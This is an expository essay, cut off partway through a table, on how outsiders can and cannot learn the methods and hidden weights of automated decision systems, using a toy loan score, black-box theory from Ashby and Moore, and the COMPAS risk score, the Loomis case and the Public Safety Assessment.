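# Black box versus algorithm: unknown mechanisms, hidden parameters and the judging of automated decisions

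## Method, parameters and mechanism: what an outsider may not know about a decision system

An automated decision system is a computer program that takes in facts about a person or a case and produces a result that somebody acts on. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and forensic laboratories use them to judge whose DNA is in a mixed sample. Critics often call these systems black boxes, by which they mean at least two things. Sometimes nobody, including the makers, can explain how the system gets from the facts to the result. In other cases the makers can explain it but keep the numbers or the program code secret. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other. For example, a court can order a company to hand over a list of weights, but it can't obtain an explanation if nobody has one.

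The vocabulary is loose, in the research literature as much as in the press, so it helps to take one small system apart. Suppose a bank decides on loans by this rule:

score = 20 + 5 × (years with a bank) − 15 × (missed payments)

The bank lends to anyone who scores 40 or more. An applicant with eight years and one missed payment scores 20 + 40 − 15 = 45 and gets the loan. An applicant with three years and no missed payments scores 35 and is refused.

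### The parts of a decision system

The loan rule is an algorithm, a finite list of steps that are each precise enough for a machine to carry out. Its method is the form of the calculation, in which each factor is multiplied by a weight, everything is added up, and the total is compared with a threshold. Its parameters are the fixed numbers in that calculation: the starting value 20, the weights 5 and −15, and the threshold 40. Another bank could use the same method with other parameters and reject half of this bank's customers.

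In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) made this distinction with an even smaller machine, n′ = n + a. The machine changes n at every step by adding a fixed amount a, so nobody can work out the next n without knowing a. Ashby thought of the parameter as a knob for the experimenter to turn. With a loan score, the bank sets the parameters and the applicant sees only the output.

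"Model" is harder to define. The control engineer Lennart Ljung works in system identification, which means building mathematical models from recorded inputs and outputs. In *Perspectives on System Identification*, he defines a model as a relationship between observed quantities that allows prediction. For him, a model class is a collection of such relationships, and estimation means using data to choose one model from the class. Many people now call estimation "learning".

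Machine learning therefore involves two algorithms, and people who talk about "the algorithm" often fail to say which they mean. Suppose the bank got its weights by running a training algorithm on the records of ten thousand old loans. This algorithm adjusts the weights until the scores match the repayments as closely as possible. It produces the second algorithm, the model 20 + 5 × years − 15 × missed payments, which the bank applies to new applicants. A bank that announces that it uses logistic regression (a standard way to estimate such weights from yes-or-no outcomes) has told its customers how it found the weights and roughly what form the score takes, but not what any of the weights are.

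The implementation is the program code that carries out the method, and it may differ from the rule on paper. If a programmer types "more than 40" where the rule has "40 or more", the system turns down an applicant with four clean years, who scores exactly 40. The code may also cap the years at ten, a step missing from the bank's description. An applicant with thirteen years and three missed payments would then score 25 points instead of the 40 due under the written rule.

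Finally, the mechanism is how the running system turns inputs into outputs, described so that a person can follow it. Anyone who has the method, the parameters and the code can work out the loan score's mechanism, but someone may have all the billions of parameters of a large neural network and still have no such description.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel has proposed a similar division, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) applies to astronomy. It distinguishes knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code implements it, and how a particular run went, including the hardware and the input data. The run is easy to forget. If a clerk mistakenly records a missed payment for an applicant with five clean years, the applicant's score drops from 45 points to 30, and neither the published rule nor the code will show why.

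### What queries can recover

Now let the bank keep its numbers secret but return a score to anyone who fills in the form. How much an outsider can find out depends mostly on what the outsider knows beforehand. Someone who knows that the score has the form a + b × years + c × missed payments faces three unknowns and needs three well-chosen queries:

- 0 years, 0 missed payments: the score is 20, so a = 20.
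- 1 year, 0 missed payments: the score is 25, so b = 5.
- 0 years, 1 missed payment: the score is 5, so c = −15.

(The threshold does not show up in these answers. To find it, the outsider has to watch which scores lead to loans.)

Someone who does not know the form gets the same three scores and can conclude much less from them. Consider a rival rule with one extra term:

score = 20 + 5 × years − 15 × missed payments − 4 × years × missed payments

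The extra term is zero whenever either factor is zero, and at least one factor is zero in each of the three queries, so the rival rule also yields 20, 25 and 5. But for the applicant with eight years and one missed payment, it yields 45 − 32 = 13 points. That applicant gets a loan under the bank's rule and a refusal under the rival, a difference that an outsider could not detect from the three answers.

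A fourth query, with one year and one missed payment, would separate these two rules, since the bank's gives 10 and the rival gives 6. However, replacing the extra term with −years × (years − 1) × missed payments produces a new rule that agrees with the bank's at all four points but gives the eight-year applicant −11. The same can be done for any finite list of queries, because one can always write a term that is zero at every point on the list and large at some other point. Probably no bank would design a loan score that way, but an outsider can dismiss such rules only from general knowledge about banks, not from the answers. Ljung acknowledges that data contain irrelevant as well as useful information, and that an investigator has to approach them with a "prejudice" of some sort, typically that nature is simple.

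Knowing the form of the rule is not always enough to find its parameters either. Engineers call a parameter identifiable if perfect, noise-free observation of the system would determine its value. Suppose the bank computed the points for each year by multiplying two internal numbers, a basic rate of 2.5 and an importance factor of 2. An outsider could learn from queries that the product is 5, but no number of queries would reveal the two factors, because 1 × 5 gives the same result.

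Many lenders return no score at all. An applicant who hears only yes or no is observing whether 20 + 5 × years − 15 × missed payments reaches 40, which is the same as asking whether

years − 3 × missed payments ≥ 4

Doubling every number in the bank's rule, to 40, 10, −30 and a threshold of 80, changes no decision. The outsider can therefore learn only the ratio of the weights, which is that one missed payment lowers the score by as much as three years raise it. Nor can the outsider learn the starting value and the threshold separately, only that together they require four years from someone with a clean record. To learn even this much, the outsider has to find the points where the decision flips, at four years with no missed payments and at seven years with one. If the form accepts only whole years, these points don't determine the ratio exactly. For example, the rule "years − 2.9 × missed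 payments ≥ 3.95" gives the same decision for everyone with nine or fewer missed payments. These gaps hardly matter for predicting loan decisions, but they would matter if the bank also used the score to set the interest rate.

Real records are messier than any of this, because applicants misremember and lenders round. Here knowledge of the form pays off in a way that one can put a number on. Ljung gives a formula due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike for what happens when someone fits a curve with d adjustable numbers to N noisy observations:

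expected squared error on new cases ≈ (1 + d/N) / (1 − d/N) × squared error on the fitted cases

With thirty observed scores and the three unknowns of the loan rule, the multiplier is 1.1/0.9, or about 1.2. An outsider who does not know the rule's form and, to be safe, uses a flexible curve with fifteen parameters gets 1.5/0.5, so the error on new applicants should be about three times as large as the fit suggested. Ljung concludes that a modeller should shrink the set of candidate models as far as insight into the object allows.

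### Black boxes and grey boxes

The phrase "black box" comes from engineering, where it was current in radar work during the Second World War. Ashby devoted a chapter to the problem, in which an engineer receives a sealed box with terminals for input and output, may apply any voltages or shocks, and has to deduce what the box contains. Engineers sometimes faced this problem in practice. When a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong, somebody had to decide without opening it whether to send it for repair or scrap it. The investigator has only what Ashby called a protocol, a record over time of input and output states, and can learn about the box only by rearranging that record. In a worked example with two input settings and four output readings, seventeen observations filled seven of the eight cells in a table showing which output reading followed each combination of input and output. The eighth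 cell stayed blank because its combination never came up.

Sometimes the same input and state lead to different outputs. If two loan applicants with the same years and the same missed payments get different scores, the outsider's list of inputs may be incomplete. Ashby compares this to a chemist's experiment that behaves erratically until somebody takes traces of chloride into account. If the investigator can't find the missing input, they can look for regularities in the averages instead of trying to predict single results.

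Even a complete record of a box's inputs and outputs is not enough to determine the mechanism inside. Ashby cited the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had shown that an unlimited number of different relay circuits can produce any given behaviour. He also described a heavy wheel, driven through a spring and turning in a trough of liquid, and an electrical circuit whose output readings can match the wheel's exactly. A bank could likewise run its loan rule as a formula or as a very large look-up table, and no applicant would see a difference.

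In 1963 the philosopher Mario Bunge developed these ideas into a general theory of black boxes and separated the tasks an investigator might face. Computing an output from a known rule and input is straightforward. Working back from an output to the input is often impossible, because different inputs can produce the same output. A loan score of 20, for example, fits an applicant with no credit history, one with three years of history and one missed payment, or one with six years and two missed payments. Inferring what kind of system produced a set of inputs and outputs also has no single answer, as with the rival loan rules.

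In 1956 Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a theorem that gives an exact version of this limit for machines with memory. Moore considered devices with a finite number of internal states, which move from state to state as inputs arrive and emit a symbol at each step. He proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have produced the same record but that some further experiment would distinguish from the original. The second machine can be a copy of the first with a counter that makes it behave differently once the original experiment is over. Similarly, a lender's program could follow the published rule for its first thousand applications and another rule from then on, and a test of those thousand applications would not reveal the second rule.

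Moore also showed that a long enough finite experiment will settle how the machine behaves from then on if the experimenter knows an upper limit on the number of internal states and the machine can get from every state to every other. Knowing this limit helps the experimenter in the same way that knowing the form helps the outsider at the bank. Without some such knowledge from a source other than the tests, no amount of testing is conclusive.

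Control engineers call a partly known system a grey box. In *Approaches to Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, Ljung grades models from white to black by how much the modeller knows about the system. A white model is derived from first principles, with every relationship written down. The lightest grey, "off-white", is a white model in which some parameters have unknown or uncertain values. Darker greys indicate weaker insight into the structure. Black models are flexible functions, such as neural networks, which modellers choose because they can approximate almost any relationship. If a lender publishes the form of its loan score but keeps the weights secret, the score is off-white to the applicant.

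Ljung and Ashby use "black" in different senses, which causes a good deal of confusion. Ljung's colours describe models that an investigator builds. The builder of a "black" model knows every number in it once it is fitted, but has no reason for its form. Ashby's black box is an object that somebody else has sealed.

### Secret keys and secret weights

Publishing a method while hiding a number it uses is not suspect in itself, since cryptography depends on this arrangement. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs stated that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, and that the only secret should be a key that users can change at will. Modern practice follows Kerckhoffs's principle. Designers publish the method for anyone to attack, and users keep only the key, a long random number, secret.

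Hardly anyone objects to keeping an encryption key secret, because outsiders can check everything they need to without it. They can choose their own key, encrypt a message, decrypt it and see that it comes back intact. This happens under every key, so whether the system works correctly does not depend on which key is in use. Users pick the key at random and can replace it later without changing any message. The key is also hard to recover by querying the system. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and designers aim for a method whose outputs give no practical help in narrowing them down.

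The weights of a score are a different kind of secret, because the correctness of the result depends on them. If the weight for a missed payment changes from −15 to −25, the applicant with eight years as a customer and one missed payment falls from 45 to 35 and loses the loan. The weight of −15 also implies that three years as a customer offset the risk signalled by one missed payment, which may be false. An outsider who runs the method with different weights learns nothing about whether the bank's are any good. The bank cannot replace its weights without treating its customers differently. The weights may not stay secret, since three queries are enough to work them out where the lender returns scores.

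A lender does have an adversary, as the user of a cipher does, because applicants may game the system. Gaming means changing what a system measures to get a better result, without changing what it is meant to predict. An applicant who borrows from a cousin to cover one instalment avoids the 15-point deduction but is no better able to repay the bank. Keeping the weights secret may make gaming harder, but it can't make it very hard in this example, since most applicants will guess that missed payments count against them, whatever the exact number is.

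### Who is in the dark, and why

The same system can be opaque to one person and clear to another. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know everything about it that bears on what it can establish. Müller adds that a refused applicant who asks "why?" wants a justification as well as a causal account. In the loan example, "The program took off 15 points for the missed payment" is a complete causal account, but the applicant may fairly reply that nobody has yet given a reason why it should be 15.

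The best-known classification of opacity, published by Jenna Burrell in 2016, identifies three sources, which Doboszewski and Elder summarise as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. All three can arise at the bank. The bank may withhold the weights. It may publish them as program code, which most applicants cannot read, though an adviser could read it for them. Or it may replace the two factors with a network of several million parameters, so that even its own engineers are no longer sure what drives a given refusal. The sources that matter most in disputes over automated decisions are secrecy, where somebody knows the mechanism but will not disclose it, and scale and complexity, where nobody can yet explain it.

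Müller classifies opacity by who does not know how a system reached its output. In shallow opacity, the people affected do not know, but the institution could find out if it wanted to. Müller treats this as a matter of power, and it can arise with any data-driven decision, with or without AI. In standard or "black box" opacity, which Müller ties to machine learning, the experts cannot explain the outcome either.

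Deep opacity concerns what a body of data might one day reveal. Suppose a customer asks the bank whether its payment records could disclose an illness, or identify a customer by name after the bank has removed the names. The bank can report what current methods extract from the file, but it cannot rule out that a later method, or combining the file with another one, would reveal more. Müller argues that even perfect experts under ideal conditions could not justify an answer, and that "informed consent" to the use of such data is therefore problematic. Publishing the loan program's entire code would do nothing to solve this privacy problem.

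Burrell's and Müller's schemes do not always match. A bank that buys its score from an outside company may know no more about the weights than its customers do. This is secrecy in Burrell's terms, but it fits Müller's shallow category only if the vendor counts as part of the institution. Writers also disagree about the phrase "black box". Müller uses it for systems that even experts cannot understand, whereas the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, as Doboszewski and Elder note, also applies it to proprietary models, so secret weights alone are enough. In the stricter sense, which goes back to Ashby, a black box is a system known only by its inputs and outputs. A score with a public method but secret numbers is instead a withheld-parameter system.

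### Four states of knowledge and three questions

An outsider may know the method, the parameters, both or neither.

| Method | Parameters | What the outsider faces | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | A transparent system, if it is simple enough to recalculate a result; with a large neural network, every number and no mechanism | Can work out the 45 points for eight years and one missed payment |
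| Known | Not known | A withheld-parameter system (a grey box) | Can recover 20, 5 and −15 from three scores, or only their proportions from yes and no |
| Not known | Known | Numbers without a formula | Has 20, 5, −15 and 40, and no idea what to multiply by what |
| Not known | Not known | A black box | Has a record of past answers and no guarantee about the next applicant |

Grounds for trust in a system are evidence, which an outsider can check, that it works as its makers claim. They are separate from how much people say they trust it. Recalculating a result is one such ground. A good track record is another, and an outsider can check it without knowing how the system works. Doboszewski and Elder point out that scientists have long relied on instruments without fully understanding how they work. They defend the use of opaque machine learning in astronomy similarly, provided that other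 methods independently check the results. A lender has a harder time meeting that condition because it sees whether the people it accepted repaid but never learns whether the people it refused would have, so its record tests only its decisions to accept.

For a decision system to be stable, the same case should get the same result on every run, and if a new version changes the result, somebody should be able to explain why. The rule should also stay accurate once people react to it. If enough applicants learn to borrow from their cousins to make their payments, a clean payment record will predict repayment less reliably than it did in the ten thousand old loans.

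A decision system is comparable with a rival if an outsider can run both on the same cases and trace any difference in their results to a cause. An outsider who has both loan rules can do this in a minute. The applicant with eight years and one missed payment scores 45 under one rule and 13 under the other, and the whole gap of 32 points comes from the term −4 × 8 × 1. An outsider who sees only a yes from one lender and a no from the other knows that the two disagree about this applicant but cannot trace the disagreement to a cause.

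## COMPAS: a published equation with the weights left out

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a risk score that resembles the loan rule with secret weights. American courts, prisons and probation offices have used it to estimate how likely a defendant or prisoner is to offend again. Its maker, Northpointe, which now does business as equivant, has published an equation for one of the COMPAS scores that names every factor but gives none of the weights.

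### What the scores predict

An officer fills in a questionnaire of up to 137 items from a person's criminal file and an interview, and the software turns some of the answers into risk scores. Northpointe's *Practitioner's Guide* (2011) describes three of these scores. The general recidivism score predicts a new misdemeanour or felony within two years, and the violent recidivism score predicts new offences against people. The pretrial score predicts whether a released defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new felony. According to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), Northpointe developed the pretrial score on 2,831 felony defendants, all from a study in one Michigan county. Most of the other items go into "needs" scales on matters such as housing and drug use, which help a probation officer plan treatment.

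For each risk, the software computes a raw score, then converts it to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the scores of a reference population. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Because the final number is a rank within the reference population, a 7 does not mean a 70 percent chance of reoffending, and the same answers can produce a different number if an agency switches to another population.

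Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections staff decide on treatment and supervision, and its use in sentencing came later. Wisconsin's corrections department chose it as its statewide tool in 2012. Broward County in Florida has used it for pretrial release decisions, and in Michigan the *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) covers its use in the reports that judges read before sentencing.

### Five factors and the letter w

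With its terms in a different order, the guide's formula for the violent recidivism score is:

score = w × noncompliance + w × past violence + w × problems with education and work − w × age at first arrest − w × current age

"Noncompliance" covers matters such as failing on probation or parole. Northpointe explains that the size of each weight depends on how strongly the factor was related to new offences in its study data. The five weights are therefore presumably different, although the equation uses the same letter for all of them. It shows that the factors are added up, that being older lowers the score, and that the other three factors raise it. Those three are subscales computed from up to 26 questionnaire items, and the company does not publish how the answers combine.

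The guide also gives the example of a hypothetical man of 51, first arrested at 33, whose history of violence is in the top tenth but who scores only 3 for violent recidivism. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, he would score 8. If w₁ is the weight on current age and w₂ the weight on age at first arrest, the change adds 26w₁ + 17w₂ to his raw score. The guide does not say how many raw points separate a 3 from an 8, and even that figure would not be enough to work out both weights. The reader therefore can't tell which of the two ages matters more.

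An applicant at the imaginary bank could recover the weights by filling in the form three times. A defendant can't do this with COMPAS, because an officer enters the answers and the defendant gets only one score.

### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for the sentencing judge included a COMPAS chart that rated him high on all three risks it measured. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed sentences that included six years of confinement.

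Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued, for three reasons, that the use of the score had violated his right to due process. Because the formula was a trade secret, he could not check that the court had sentenced him on accurate information. The score described groups of offenders, whereas he was entitled to an individualized sentence. It also took gender into account.

Loomis lost in the Wisconsin Supreme Court (*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, 2016). The justices accepted that he could not examine how COMPAS calculates risk, but pointed out that his report listed 21 questions with the answers, including twelve earlier arrests, and that he could have corrected any mistakes. He could also have argued that other facts made the score wrong. The case was not a very good test of the score's influence, because the sentencing judge had said the sentence would have been exactly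 the same without it.

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, setting the terms of probation, or asking whether someone can safely be supervised in the community. On that last question the score may not be the determinative factor. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must now list these limits and warn the judge that:

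- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and determines the scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin;
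- the company developed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The court said the list should change as evidence comes in, so a validation study in Wisconsin would remove or alter the fourth item.

Loomis argued that COMPAS treats being male as a risk factor. The state replied that the software applies the same formula to men and women, and that it uses gender only when converting the raw score, by comparing each person with others of the same gender. Nobody could show which account was right, but the court still concluded that using gender promotes accuracy. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it works and had got few answers. They had also turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief, which Abrahamson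 called a mistake.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, as Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records.

### A wrong answer with an unknown effect

The Wisconsin court gave considerable weight to Loomis's ability to check his answers. Checking did little to help Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner whom the parole board refused to release in 2016, despite a strong record of rehabilitation, after COMPAS rated him a high risk. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported the following year that Rodríguez had found a wrong answer on his questionnaire. But he could not find out how much that question counted, so he could not show the board what his score should have been. In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Chouldechova (2020) includes his story among those that support open formulas.

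Such errors are probably common. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) considers what would happen if one answer in a hundred were wrong. With 137 independent answers, about 75 percent of questionnaires would contain at least one error. Only 26 of the items count toward the violent score, and about 23 percent of questionnaires would have an error among those. Such an error might move the score by a whole category or not at all, depending on the item's weight.

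Rudin and colleagues also looked for scores that seemed wrong, and found people in Broward County with long records and very low scores for violence. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, but the lowest possible score of 1. Northpointe tells officers in its guide to expect some results like this, because a late first arrest and a higher current age can outweigh a violent past, as they do for the hypothetical man of 51. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the low scores come from bad data, a faulty calculation or the formula working as intended. Anyone with the weights and the completed questionnaire could find out by redoing the calculation.

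### What ProPublica could count and what it had to assume

In May 2016, two months before the Loomis ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS. *Machine Bias* reports that Northpointe had told the reporters the basics of the formula but considered the specific calculations proprietary, so they studied the scores instead. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Through a public records request to the Broward County sheriff, the reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for 18,610 people, of whom 11,757 had been scored before trial. They matched these people with court records by name and date of birth, and a random check of 400 matches found that 3.75 percent were wrong. For the 7,214 people with two years of follow-up, they treated a medium or high score as a prediction of a new offence and counted the wrong predictions.

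| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new offence, but scored medium or high | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| New offence, but scored low | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Scored medium or high, and had a new offence | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica called the score biased because of the first two rows. Northpointe disputed this, as did Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, who blamed faulty statistics. The third row supports Northpointe, since a medium or high score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. The rows are compatible. In this sample, 51 percent of the black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants had a new offence on record. When the rates differ like this, an imperfect score cannot be equally reliable in the third row's sense and also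 make both kinds of mistake equally often for both groups.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that these counts include too many reoffenders because the reporters applied the two-year cutoff correctly to people without a new offence but not to those with one. This inflates the percentages in the third row but leaves those in the first two largely unaffected, because each of those is a share of only the reoffenders or only the people who did not reoffend.

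These figures count COMPAS's mistakes, which can be done without knowing its formula. But ProPublica also made a claim about what drives the score. The reporters fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants to see which characteristics went with a medium or high score. They reported that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get one than white defendants of the same gender and age group with similar records and the same later behaviour. For the violent score the figure was 77 percent. The regression sorted defendants into three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended this regression after Northpointe objected to the analysis.

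### The bend in the age curve

Rudin and colleagues tested the age terms in the published equation with much the same Broward data. For people who were first arrested at their current age and have the lowest possible value on every subscale, the two ages in the equation are equal, so it reduces to −(w₁ + w₂) × age, plus a constant. This is a straight line, whatever the weights are. Everyone else of the same age should score higher, because an earlier first arrest or a worse record can only add points. If the equation is right, a plot of raw scores against age should therefore have a straight lower edge.

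The edge that they found was curved. They fitted it with straight segments, using 92 people with no known criminal history for the violent score:

| Age | Change in raw violent score per extra year |
|---|---|
| Up to 21.8 | −0.205 |
| 21.8 to 34.5 | −0.070 |
| 34.5 to 47.9 | −0.040 |
| Over 47.9 | −0.026 |

Getting a year older lowers the score about eight times as much at age 20 as at age 50. The general recidivism score also falls faster at younger ages, but the difference is smaller.

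This would undermine ProPublica's regression. On the fitted curve, a 19-year-old scores 0.71 raw points more than a 24-year-old with an equally clean record, yet the regression puts both in the same age group. If the black defendants in a group tend to be younger than the white defendants in it, part of the effect of age will appear in the regression as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues report that race and age are correlated in these data. They subtracted their age curve from the scores and used criminal history, with and without race, to predict the remainder. For the violent score, adding race reduced the typical error of a linear model only from 0.472 to 0.464. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are taken into account.

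Their reconstruction also assumes that at most ages the data include somebody with the lowest value on every subscale. They had all four items of the criminal involvement subscale and eight of the nine on violence, but none of the twelve on education and work. If hardly any 19-year-olds get the lowest value for education and work, because few have a steady job, the lower edge would rise at young ages and look bent even if the formula were linear in age. Rudin and colleagues say that only the designers of COMPAS can verify their hypotheses. Criminal history also explained surprisingly little of what remained after they subtracted age, so survey answers that they did not have may account for much of the score.

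Their criticism applies to ProPublica's regression but not to its table of mistakes, which assumed nothing about age. They argue separately that a model using only age would be as "unfair" as COMPAS by the table's measure.

Outsiders could not check even the public claim about COMPAS's method, that it multiplies age by a weight. With the weights and the subscale rules, they could have calculated scores for a few hundred people and compared them with the actual COMPAS scores. Without this information, they could not tell whether a mismatch came from the age term, the missing survey answers or a typing error.

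### Does a secret formula make a black box?

Two Northpointe representatives, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, answered the article in the same journal. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes their main points and responds to them.

Jackson and Mendoza first replied that the critics had mistaken an informal description for a technical one. The guide is for practitioners, they wrote, and "discussions of appropriate variable transformations are beyond its scope". Rudin and colleagues answered that the description is an equation, and that practitioners and reporters could easily read it the way the critics had. They suggested that the true version might use f(age) and g(age at first arrest) in place of the plain ages, with f and g kept secret. Northpointe's reply does not quite confirm this, but it makes a nonlinear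 dependence on age much easier to believe. If the ages do pass through undisclosed functions, COMPAS is more than a withheld-parameter system, because part of the method is missing as well as the weights.

The company also objected that every agency using its tools "already has full access to all risk variables, logic, scoring processes" and guidelines. Rudin and colleagues answered that the agency is not the person being scored. The defendant in Wisconsin instead gets a notice that the calculation is proprietary. An agency's access also may not mean that anyone in the courtroom knows the logic, since at the Loomis hearing the state's own lawyer could not explain to the justices how COMPAS works.

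The third reply was that the critics "conflate complexity of method, complexity of model, interpretability, and secrecy". Northpointe described COMPAS as a logistic regression on a small number of transformed factors, which is among the simplest kinds of statistical model. It added that the critics' own alternatives came from a branch-and-bound search, which is neither simple nor easy to interpret. Rudin and colleagues replied that a training algorithm is different from the model it produces. One of their searches had produced a rule that predicts an arrest if the person is a man of 19 or 20, or is 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors at any age. They don't recommend using the rule, but anyone can see what it does and criticise it, no matter how elaborate the search was. They consider COMPAS a black box, however simple its formula, because the formula is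 proprietary and outsiders don't know it.

In a more technical objection, the company noted that when Rudin and colleagues tested for a remaining effect of age, they removed current age from the inputs but kept age at first arrest, which carries much of the same information. They replied that they had looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest and found none, which only partly answers the objection. The company also told them that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges. This detail improved their reconstruction, since the pattern for criminal history became somewhat clearer when they redid their plots with arrests.

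Northpointe can presumably explain every score, so COMPAS is opaque because of secrecy rather than complexity. The difference hardly matters to a defendant who has only the result and a list of answers. People also tend to use "black box" for both kinds of opacity. The *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024), a submission to the US Justice Department's research agency, uses the term for a system that produces its outputs through a hidden process, whether or not somebody understands it. If COMPAS is a logistic regression, though, the company could end the secrecy by publishing a page of numbers.

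Under the Loomis ruling, judges are to weigh the score together with everything else they know. Rudin and colleagues ask how a judge can do this without knowing how many points the defendant has already received for age or criminal record. A judge who adds something for a long record may be counting it twice. One who wants to give credit for a new drug treatment programme doesn't know how much to subtract.

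Publishing the formula would not answer every complaint. Chouldechova objects that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to detect in a simple model than in a black box. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the weight on prior arrests in the published formula will still look reasonable. Rudin and colleagues accept that some biases are found by other means, but think an open formula makes bias much easier to find in many real cases.

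### COMPAS against lay people and a two-factor rule

Companies often defend secrecy as necessary for a better product, so it matters whether COMPAS predicts better than free formulas. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested this in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. They wrote short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's Broward data, giving sex, age and criminal history but not race. Four hundred people recruited online each read fifty descriptions and predicted whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years. The majority of the twenty predictions for each defendant was right 67.0 percent of the time, compared with 65.2 percent for COMPAS on the same defendants. Dressel and Farid then fitted a model with only two factors, age and the number of previous convictions, and its accuracy was 66.8 percent.

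In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant complained that Dressel and Farid had described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when the vast majority of those are needs factors that play no part in the risk score. The correction is fair, but it does not change the accuracy figures. The company's more serious complaint was that the study lacked an independent sample for validation. Dressel and Farid fitted their two-factor model to some Broward defendants and tested it on others, whereas COMPAS had been developed elsewhere. The lay people also had help, because they learned after each prediction whether it was right. When Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 without this feedback, people did worse and the statistical models outperformed them.

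The result for the two-factor model has held up better. Justice Abrahamson's opinion in Loomis cites an earlier study of parolees by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues, in which gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. COMPAS still did better than guessing in ProPublica's own analysis. Given two defendants, it ranked their risk correctly 63.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Northpointe had reported 68 percent, and a New York state study cited in Loomis found the accuracy satisfactory. Such track records give some grounds for trust, but they have to be established separately for each population.

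They are also averages. If the two-factor model calls a defendant low risk and COMPAS gives the same person an 8, an outsider can see exactly how the model reached its result but cannot find out why COMPAS differs. An outsider could explain such a difference with the Public Safety Assessment, a rival score whose points are all published.

### What the company has disclosed since

equivant's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) describes a product still on sale for pretrial services, jails, prisons, probation and parole. It prints the same violent recidivism equation as the 2011 edition, with w in every place. In California, a new tool called the CAPA was due to replace the pretrial scale, according to Stanford Law School. By 2020, as Rudin and colleagues reported, the company was trying to make its model public under a patent. They welcomed this as a big change. A patent application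 has to describe an invention well enough for others to reproduce it, but it need not include the particular weights that each agency's version uses.

It is unclear from these documents how widely agencies use COMPAS in 2026, or whether someone scored today could obtain the weights. The Loomis ruling requires only a warning that the weights are secret, while European law gives people a right to some explanation of automated decisions. A defendant in Wisconsin who wants to know how an error affected the score would still depend on the company being willing to explain it.

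## The Public Safety Assessment: a risk score anyone can recalculate

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) does much the same job as the COMPAS pretrial scale, but its makers have published every weight. American courts use it shortly after an arrest, when a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial and on what conditions. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (now Arnold Ventures), a philanthropy, funded its development, and courts can use it for free. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, call it the most widely used pretrial risk assessment, with hundreds of localities in at least 26 states using it.

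### Nine factors, three scores

Court staff can fill in the PSA from records, without interviewing the defendant. It has nine factors, which cover age, the current charge and criminal history, and it leaves out race and gender. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) explains that researchers picked these nine from the records of 1.5 million cases because they best predicted three outcomes: missing a court hearing ("failure to appear"), a new arrest before the case ends, and a new arrest for a violent offence. Each outcome has its own points, which Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out in full:

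| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | – | 2 if 22 or younger | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if the person is 20 or younger |
| Another charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
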